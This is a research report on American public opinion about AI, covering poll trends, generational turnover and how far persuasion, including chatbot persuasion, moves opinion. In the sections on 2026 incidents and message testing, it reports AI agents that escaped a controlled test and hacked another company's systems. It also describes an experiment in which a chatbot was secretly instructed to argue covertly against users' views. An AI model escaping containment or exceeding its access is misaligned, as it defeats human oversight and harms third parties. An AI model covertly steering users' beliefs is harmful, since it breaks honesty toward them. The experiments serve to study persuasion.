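These are age groups rather than cohorts, so some of the people in them changed. By 2026, about a quarter of the 18–29 group were people who had been too young for the 2023 survey. If everyone else in the group had stayed at 42%, 94% of the newcomers would have to be concerned to bring the group up to 55%, so many young adults must have changed their minds. People who were in their late forties in 2023 have since joined the 50–64 group, but they would have lowered its figure by only about two points.

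Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% to 47%. Because the total barely changed, the share among adults 30 and older must have fallen by about five points.

Gallup and Pew disagree about what happened between those dates. Gallup's national figure fell to 31% in 2025 and rose eight points the next year, while Pew's total barely moved. Gallup also found that negative views grew in every age group between 2025 and 2026, whereas Pew found that concern was still falling among people aged 50 to 64. The rise among the young is the better established of the two movements because both pollsters found a large one.

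### Jobs, harm and pace

Answers to other repeated questions changed more than answers to Pew's in 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University, which calls randomly generated phone numbers, asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the trends for that question and for one on jobs, and the table shows them beside Pew's and Gallup's.

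| Pollster | Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| Pew Research Center | Fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
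| Gallup | Fewer jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |

The Gallup and Quinnipiac levels aren't comparable because the questions differ. Gallup offers "equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac offers no middle answer. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

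The pollsters agree most closely about jobs. All three found a growing majority expecting losses, and both Pew and Gallup found a rise of 12 or 13 points among adults under 30. But Gallup had recorded 75% before the dip to 73% in 2025, so its rise over the longer period is only four points. Pew's series also shows that people can expect more job losses without feeling more concerned overall. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose three points between 2024 and 2026, while the share more concerned than excited fell nine points.

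Part of the large rise in perceived harm in Quinnipiac's polling came from people forming a view for the first time. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points. This is to be expected on a new issue, and it suggests the rise can't continue at the same speed, because fewer people are still undecided.

In the same 11 months, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Opinions of AI have so far worsened as use has grown, at least nationally, whereas contact with gay people made Americans more supportive of same-sex marriage.

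A clear majority of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but there is little sign that this share has changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February 2026. The polling company YouGov (2026) found 65% at the end of May and 63% in late July. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64% in the autumn. Because these four results come from three pollsters rather than one series, they can't rule out a change of a few points.

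Question wording can change results by more than the whole shift in that sequence. Less than three weeks before its 65% reading, YouGov had found 71% on a similar question. The three answers in that poll (too fast, about right and too slow) added up to 100%, leaving no one unsure, whereas 16% were unsure on Pew's question. Treating the two YouGov polls as a trend would suggest that worry fell six points in May.

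The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) covers a different side of opinion, including whether AI systems have moral standing. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses its 2023 data to study trust, perceived risk and regulation. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour restrictions, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Because the analysis covers a single year, it provides a baseline for later surveys but can't show change over time, including whether views of AI's moral standing have moved along with concern.

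### Random samples and volunteers

Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and NORC all use probability samples, meaning they choose people at random from the population. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, while Pew and Gallup survey panels they recruited at random. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and selects and weights respondents to match the population on traits such as age, race and education. Weighting can't correct for traits it leaves out, such as willingness to sign up for online surveys.

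Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison because they can be badly inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of under-30s said the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

On AI, the two kinds of sample give similar results for the country but different results for the young. YouGov's July figure on the pace of AI, 63%, matches Pew's from February. Results on the economy are also similar. In YouGov's late May poll, 41% of Americans expected AI's effects on the economy to be more negative than positive, and 17% expected the reverse. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses a probability panel, had found 38% and 19% a few months earlier.

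YouGov and Annenberg, however, found opposite patterns by age. YouGov found more pessimism about the economy among people aged 45 and over (45%) than among younger adults (36%). Annenberg found 45% among adults under 30, 44% among those aged 30 to 49, 32% among those aged 50 to 64, and 29% among those over 65. The small differences in question wording are unlikely to explain the reversal. Annenberg is probably right, because Pew and Gallup both find under-30s especially negative about AI's effect on society. Young people who join an online panel such as YouGov's may like technology more than other young people do. YouGov's national totals are useful, but its age differences on AI are a poor basis for forecasts about generations.

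Even among probability samples, the age pattern depends on the question. In Pew's 2026 survey, people over 65 were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In Annenberg's survey that summer, they were the least likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country, with 30% doing so, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Perhaps older people dislike AI in their own lives more than they fear its effect on the country.

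### The same people, four months apart

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, so its surveys can directly track whether individuals changed their minds. In the full samples, the share who expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative went from 42% to 39%, well within sampling error. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, the average change was −1.4 points, with a likely range from −5.1 to +2.3.

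Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points in four months among the same 1,241 people, with a likely range of 9.0 to 16.1. People can evidently change their minds quickly about local data centres while their general feeling about AI stays the same.

Individual answers were less steady than the total. People's expectations for the country in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.64, while answers about same-sex marriage four years apart had a correlation of 0.70. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but views on AI seem to be less settled than views on same-sex marriage were. Views on AI might therefore change more easily, or people might just be answering carelessly. A third interview would help show which.

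### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

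Few pollsters asked an identical question before and after, and those that did found small changes:

- Reuters and the polling company Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since they began asking in March.
- Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% expecting more harm than good in their daily lives in September, against 55% in March.

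Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, and they go in opposite directions. Neither comparison is ideal, because Quinnipiac's covers six months, in which opinion could have softened and then hardened again, and some of the news may already have reached people before Reuters and Ipsos's August poll.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a bigger shift. It draws on a survey from September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But that survey covered registered voters, while YouGov's July poll covered all adult citizens. Voters tend to be older and better educated than other adults, so a difference between the two polls could reflect who was surveyed as well as a change in opinion.

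YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this risk rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. With so long a gap between readings, the incidents could account for anything from none of the rise among liberals to most of it.

The incidents probably moved general opinion by less than five points in the first weeks, and perhaps not at all, whereas Three Mile Island cut support for nuclear power by about 12 points at first. The effect may have been smaller because the public was already negative. Only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned in June, so any new worry had to come mainly from the 37% who felt both equally. It may also have been smaller because a hacked company is hard to picture, and people who heard about the hack had no reason to fear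 for their own homes. The incidents could still have a slower effect, since Japanese opinion took months to turn after the Fukushima accident.

Repeated survey data from other countries are much scarcer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings about the technology in September 2026, suggests that British opinion has moved in the same direction as American opinion. Other countries may not have followed. Americans and Germans reacted very differently to the Fukushima nuclear accident, and countries also differ in how much their people use AI, how much they trust the companies behind it and how much work they expect to lose to it.

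## How much could generational turnover alone change opinion on AI?

The effect of turnover depends on how many people become adults each year, how many adults die, and how much the two groups' opinions differ. Official figures for the first two are available for the United States.

The United States had 269.8 million adults on July 1, 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). About 4.1 million people turn 18 each year, based on the 24.8 million 12- to 17-year-olds listed for 2026 in *Child population*, a federal table of counts and projections. Stetkiewicz and Searles give a similar figure in *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote*, estimating that close to 8.5 million young people joined the electorate between the 2024 and 2026 elections, or 4.25 million a year. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) count 3.09 million deaths in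 2025 in *Mortality in the United States*, about 1% of them children.

Newcomers therefore make up about 1.5% of adults each year, and about 1.1% of adults die. If nobody changes their mind:

yearly change = 1.5% × (newcomers' figure − national figure) + 1.1% × (national figure − figure among those who die)

This calculation measures turnover as Firebaugh defines it, but uses birthdays and deaths instead of a regression. When the national figure is midway between those of the two groups, turnover moves it each year by 1.3% of the gap between them. For a 10-point gap, that is 0.13 points a year.

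Pollsters don't publish separate results for 18-year-olds or for people in their last year of life, so adults under 30 and adults over 65 have to stand in for them. Using the older group is reasonable, since 77% of the Americans who died in 2025 were 65 or older.

### Turnover from 2021 to 2026

Pew's first and latest surveys on concern about AI are a little over four and a half years apart. In that time, almost 20 million Americans (about 7% of today's adults) turned 18, and about 14 million adults (5%) died. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 43% of those over 65 and 37% of all adults. Turnover alone would have lowered the national figure by about 0.7 points (7% × (31 − 37) + 5% × (37 − 43) ≈ −0.7).

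Concern actually rose by 15 points, so people changing their minds account for the whole rise, plus about 0.7 points that offset turnover. Using the widest gap in the series instead of the 2021 gap makes little difference. If the gap had been 20 points throughout, as it was in 2024, turnover would have lowered concern by about 1.3 points. Even if every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, and nobody who died had been, turnover would have added only about six points.

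Following the same cohorts gives a second check. People aged 18 to 29 in the 2021 survey were about 23 to 34 in the 2026 one. McClain and Park do not report results for those exact ages, so the 2026 column below averages their age groups, weighted by how many years of each cohort's age range fall in each group.

| Age in 2021 | Age in 2026 | Concerned in 2021 | Concerned in 2026 (estimate) | Change |
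|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 23–34 | 31% | 53% | +22 |
| 30–49 | 35–54 | 34% | 50% | +16 |
| 50–64 | 55–69 | 41% | 51% | +10 |
| 65 and over | 70 and over | 43% | 59% | +16 |

The estimates could be off by a few points, because people aged 30 to 34 may not have the same views as everyone else under 50. But every cohort became more concerned, and the youngest probably changed the most. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

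### Two, five and ten years ahead

The same formula can project future change. The table shows how many percentage points turnover alone would move the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Opinions of newcomers and of those who die | Per year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 (55% and 59%) | −0.03 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| As in 2024 (39% and 59%) | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
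| A 40-point gap, in either direction | ±0.5 | ±1.0 | ±2.6 | ±5.2 |

The changes in the first row are too small for any poll to detect. The last row is an upper limit because it is based on a 40-point gap, which is twice the widest gap Pew has found on this question and wider than the 34-point gap between generations on same-sex marriage in 2003.

An ageing population barely changes the ceiling on how much turnover can shift opinion. The number of 12- to 17-year-olds should fall to 23.0 million by 2036, so fewer people will turn 18 each year. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the number of people aged 65 or older will grow by 1.6% a year, so more adults will die each year. Newcomers' share of adults drops to a little over 1.3% and the share who die rises towards 1.3%, so their sum stays about the same.

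A 40-point gap also could open only if many people changed their minds first. Suppose concern among over-65s stayed at 59% and concern among under-30s fell from 55% to 19%. Under-30s are about a fifth of adults, so this would lower the national figure by about seven points. Turnover would then take roughly 14 years to lower it by another seven.

### The direction depends on the question

Turnover would slightly lower the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI, but it would raise some other measures of unease. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey on AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of those over 65 and 40% of all adults. If people kept these opinions, turnover would raise the negative share by nearly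 0.2 points a year.

Part of that 13-point gap exists because older people are less likely to have a view. Among over-65s, 21% were not sure, against 8% of under-30s. Among those who gave a view, 52% of under-30s and 44% of over-65s expected a negative effect, a gap of eight points. In every age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so turnover alone would barely change opinion on that question.

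### What teenagers think

These projections assume that people who turn 18 over the next few years will answer like today's adults under 30, but teenagers currently answer quite differently. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. On the same question about society, 31% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one. When asked about AI's effect on their own lives, 36% were positive and 15% negative.

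This is enough to reverse the effect of turnover on opinion. All of those teenagers will be adults by the end of 2030. Over five years, turnover will lower the share of adults who expect AI to harm society by about 0.8 points if the teenagers keep their views, and raise it by about 0.9 points if they adopt the views of today's under-30s. The two forecasts differ by less than the margin of error of a typical poll.

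The second forecast seems more likely. A 22-point difference in negative views is very large for two groups born about eight years apart, and part of it probably comes from leaving school and looking for work. A chatbot that helps with homework may look different to someone applying for a first job. If so, that part is an age effect, and each new group of teenagers will start out fairly positive and then become more negative. Some of the difference may also come from the surveys, since Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents and interviewed them a few months before the adults, at a time when young people's views were changing quickly.

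Other surveys also find teenagers more positive than their elders:

- Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that studies children and technology, found that 12- to 17-year-olds in the United States were generally more optimistic about AI than parents were.
- In its European survey, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 59% of teenagers thought AI would help society in the long term, against 40% of parents. Common Sense Media lists the countries as Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.
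- In Britain, Forrest (2026), in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, reports that 66% of 2,087 teenagers were not worried about AI and 28% were.

The 19-point European gap between teenagers and parents would change adult opinion slowly, because most parents of teenagers have decades to live. If every adult in those countries shared the parents' views and every teenager kept their own, the share of adults who think AI will help society would rise by about 0.3 points a year. This assumes that newcomers make up 1.5% of adults each year, as in America.

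### Immigration and younger countries

Immigration can also shift public opinion without anyone changing their mind, because it changes who is in the adult population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) shows that the number of American adults grew by 12.1 million between April 2020 and July 2025. About six million more people turned 18 than died as adults, so immigration must account for roughly the other six million, or 2% of adults.

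These immigrants may have been less worried about AI than other Americans. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. If the immigrants were 20 points less concerned, they lowered the national figure by about 0.4 points, which makes the 15-point rise slightly harder to explain unless people changed their minds.

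Immigration will probably matter less in the next few years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that net immigration fell to 410,000 in 2025 and projects an average of 1.2 million a year after 2036. With the same 20-point difference, 1.2 million immigrants a year would move national opinion by less than 0.1 points a year. The Iowa Data Center's *2025 Population estimates for the U.S. and States* (2026) reports that net migration recently fell from 2.7 million, and even that higher level would move opinion by only 0.2 points a year.

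Generational turnover could not change opinion much faster in older countries than in the United States. In Japan, about 1.6 million people die and about 1.1 million turn 18 each year, in an adult population of roughly 105 million. Deaths account for a larger share of turnover there, but turnover could still change opinion by at most about half a percentage point a year.

Turnover is faster in countries with young populations. About half of Nigerians are under 18, so roughly 4% of the country's adults turned 18 in the past year. If another 1% of adults die each year, a 40-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults would shift opinion by about one point a year, or ten points in a decade. That is still slower than the yearly rise in American concern since 2021, and nobody has yet measured such a gap on AI.

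### Will today's young keep their views?

Young people were less concerned about AI than older people in Pew's 2021 survey, but their concern later rose. A forecast based on that survey and generational turnover alone would have wrongly predicted that concern would slowly fall.

Young people's feelings about AI have also shifted within a year. Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 for *The AI Paradox* (2026). It found that 22% said AI made them excited, down 14 points since 2025. The hopeful share fell nine points to 18%, while the angry share rose nine points to 31%. The two surveys were a year apart and shared about 15 of 16 birth years, so nearly all of the change happened within cohorts.

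Daily users of AI were far more positive about it than people who never used it, but the share of daily users who felt excited still dropped by 18 points. The share of young workers who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% in 2025 to 48% a year later.

Students still at school were a little less pessimistic than young adults in the same survey. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that 74% of the students thought AI tools built to finish tasks faster would make learning harder in future, compared with 83% of the young adults. This gap is much smaller than the one Pew found between teenagers and adults under 30, which is another reason not to base a forecast on Pew's results for teenagers.

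Views on AI could still settle later. People now in their twenties may be forming lasting opinions of it, as many people do about politics at that age. Showing this would take several years of steady answers from the same cohorts, and so far their answers have changed more than any other group's.

### When turnover would matter

Turnover could decide a very close vote. If a ballot measure on AI had 49% support and young adults remained 20 points more supportive than old ones, five years of turnover might raise support above half. Turnover would affect elections more slowly than surveys, though, because new adults vote less. Stetkiewicz and Searles report that 18% of eligible 18- and 19-year-olds voted in the 2022 midterm elections, against 24% of people in their twenties.

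Turnover takes decades to produce larger effects. If young and old differ by 40 points, each cohort keeps its view, and the national figure is midway between them, turnover would move opinion by about 20 points in 40 years. The whole country would then hold the view that the young hold now. Opinion on the library ban moved this way over 47 years, because each cohort kept its view.

An age gap on AI would have to be just as durable, lasting through changes in the technology, in the jobs it affects and in what people mean by "AI". Later cohorts would also have to agree with today's young people. Pew's widest gap, 20 points in 2024, narrowed to nine points in 2025 and four in 2026.

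## How far can deliberate persuasion move people, and for how long?

A group that can't wait for generational turnover has to persuade people who are already adults. Most of the good evidence on how well that works comes from election campaigns, and it is discouraging. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters picked at random and left others alone. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate Americans chose. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

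They found two exceptions. Contact persuaded voters when a candidate took an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign spent unusually heavily on finding persuadable voters. It also seemed to work when a campaign reached people long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but that effect faded. Advertising does little better, changing vote choice by less than one percentage point according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

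It is hard to change voters' minds in a general election because most already know which party they prefer. Opinion on an AI law is probably easier to change, at least until the parties take clear sides.

Deep canvassing, in which the canvasser holds a long conversation and listens without judging, has a better record than ordinary campaigning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) cites field experiments in which extended conversations with canvassers durably shifted political attitudes. But the listening may not be what makes these conversations persuasive. The paper also cites a study in which adding skilled non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. In the paper's own experiments, people who relied on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than people who relied on facts.

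### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled human persuaders could. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, three of them on political attitudes. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that talked about something unrelated to politics. After exchanging text messages, typically for 14 minutes, the participant rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

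The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the unrelated chat did.

| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

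The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

The AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted the persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

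So the technique depends on somebody sitting through a dense argument for a quarter of an hour. These participants were paid to do that.

### When nobody asked for the argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, so that they got used to it. They then split 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight more weeks:

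- One group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- A third used the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a likely range of zero to 0.069, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

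Much of the difference came from how many people encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the second group had. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, and by the end 60% had encountered it. They had chosen a subject with many natural openings for the argument and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Such openings are rarer in real use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, during a week just over a month before the midterms.

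The covert argument also had little effect on the people who encountered it. Their views shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

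Timing explains part of the tenfold gap between the two methods. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, whereas most covert messages were days or weeks old. People who'd had an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours showed an effect of 0.099, about three times the group average, although this comparison was not randomised. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 15% of its original size, it would have been about 0.05, not far above the covert effect.

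### How much is left later

That 15% comes from the longest follow-up available. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people from the three attitude experiments did so, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (likely range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

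Their fourth experiment, on charity, ended the same way. AI raised the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to Save the Children by about 21 percentage points, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. Four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 to divide, neither effect was detectable.

The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, though they analysed both with the same models. Participants returned at similar rates whether they had talked to AI or to a human. The follow-up is good evidence, and its result is much less favourable to AI than the headline result.

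Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study that Hackenburg also led, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to the model GPT-4o remained after one month.

AI persuasion first drew wide attention through experiments around elections. In late summer 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, while Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. According to Vargiu and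 Nai, a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced effects of more than ten points. Few voters would have had a settled view on that measure, so it may be the better guide to how far persuasion can move opinion on AI.

Lin and colleagues surveyed the presidential sample again more than a month later. They measured how well each person's change immediately after the chat predicted that person's change at the follow-up, on a scale where 1 would mean that the whole change had lasted and 0 that none of it had. The result was 0.34. About 16% of participants did not return, and the figure falls to 0.25 assuming that all of them went back to their original view.

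This is a more generous test than comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, the usual way to measure an experiment's effect. When Lin and colleagues made that comparison, the remaining gap was 26% of the original but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They argue, using simulations, that the usual comparison often misses real persistence because a faded effect is small and some people drop out. That is fair, but the one-third figure still depends on correlations in individuals' answers rather than on the random assignment.

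The table compares the follow-ups. The three-week figure comes from a separate test in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
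| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | More than a month | 34%, or 25% on the cautious assumption |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | About 10 months | 15% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans | About 10 months | 5%, possibly none |

The rows cover different topics, models and people, so they don't form a single curve, but they do suggest how the effect fades. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). Since about 15% remained, most of the change probably disappears within weeks and a small part stays. That would match the panel surveys, in which most new answers were temporary and a few lasted.

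### Messages about AI itself

Nobody has yet run an experiment on opinion about AI that is as good as these. The existing tests are small, and none measured opinion after the day people saw the message.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one of the earliest tests of persuasion about AI risk. In December 2022 the Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, an article or video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items. Average concern rose in every group, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

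Neither test had a control group, so part of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers wanted, or from thinking about extinction for ten minutes. The Observatory found that items from more trusted outlets, such as *The Economist*, did better than items from Fox News. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 50 people and the articles differed as well as the outlets.

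Before showing participants anything, the Observatory asked them to list three possible causes of human extinction. In December 2022, 6.9% mentioned AI, and four months later 12.3% did. The Observatory thinks the surge of news coverage after ChatGPT's release may explain the rise, but the first sample included Dutch people and the second did not, which could account for part of the difference.

The audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 was far more motivated. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and took more from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the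 probability people gave, before and after, that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The median of 70% makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median reached 70% because the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

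The design is also in some ways the weakest of the set. It had no control group, and the paper's two authors were the speaker and the moderator. The 89 people who completed both surveys were about half of those who attended, and they had chosen to come to a talk about a book with that title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll three years earlier.

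The 15 participants who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none lowered theirs. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of three. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the results fit the idea that an argument moves people most when they first hear it. If that is right, each further round of publicity will move fewer people, because fewer will be new to the argument.

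Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They found little or no effect in a sample of Americans with no special interest in the subject. To check that reading could change people's views in a single session, they gave another 97 readers a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms.

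Those readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. This is the best-supported result in this group of tests because everyone answered the same question before and after. They also became less confident that safety testing works, but that finding is weaker. The researchers asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, and the second set may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. The results were inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, although that was close to the packet's subject. The packet did not change views on whether AI will replace human workers. A frightening text can evidently make people more negative about a technology in general without convincing them of the text's particular claims.

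Two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026 tested which arguments persuade people. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show their reaction. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

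In the second round, Engagious replaced the chief executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". A third script, which promised great gains in health, food and prosperity, did badly.

Engagious gives no figures, sample sizes or control group, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the story. It was also looking for an effective message in favour of regulation, which makes the failure of the optimistic script less informative, since a company with something to sell might have written a better one. The practical lesson is more believable than the measured improvement, because an actual event gave people a reason to take seriously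 a risk they had dismissed when executives described it. National polls barely moved after the same incident, so the story may be much more effective when someone tells it to people directly than when they come across it in the news.

If the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first test faded as the effects of AI conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about one point would remain after ten months. It might fade less, because people new to a subject have no earlier view to return to, or because fresh news keeps reminding them of it. Only a follow-up survey could show whether it does, and one would be cheap to run.

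### From one person to a whole country

The effect of a campaign on average opinion is a product of three numbers:

change in the average = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

If a campaign reached 10% of adults and moved them as far as the AI persuaders did, the average across all adults would rise by 0.10 × 12.9 = 1.3 points. Ten months later, it would be 0.10 × 1.9 = 0.2 points above where it started. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of reach and for human persuaders.

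| Share of adults reached | AI, immediately | AI, ten months later | Humans, immediately | Humans, ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.04 |
| 30% | +3.9 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 100% | +12.9 | +1.9 | +7.3 | +0.4 |

As the bottom row shows, even if every adult in the country had one conversation with the most persuasive system that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average would be about two points higher ten months later. A campaign therefore can't produce a lasting five-point change by reaching more people once.

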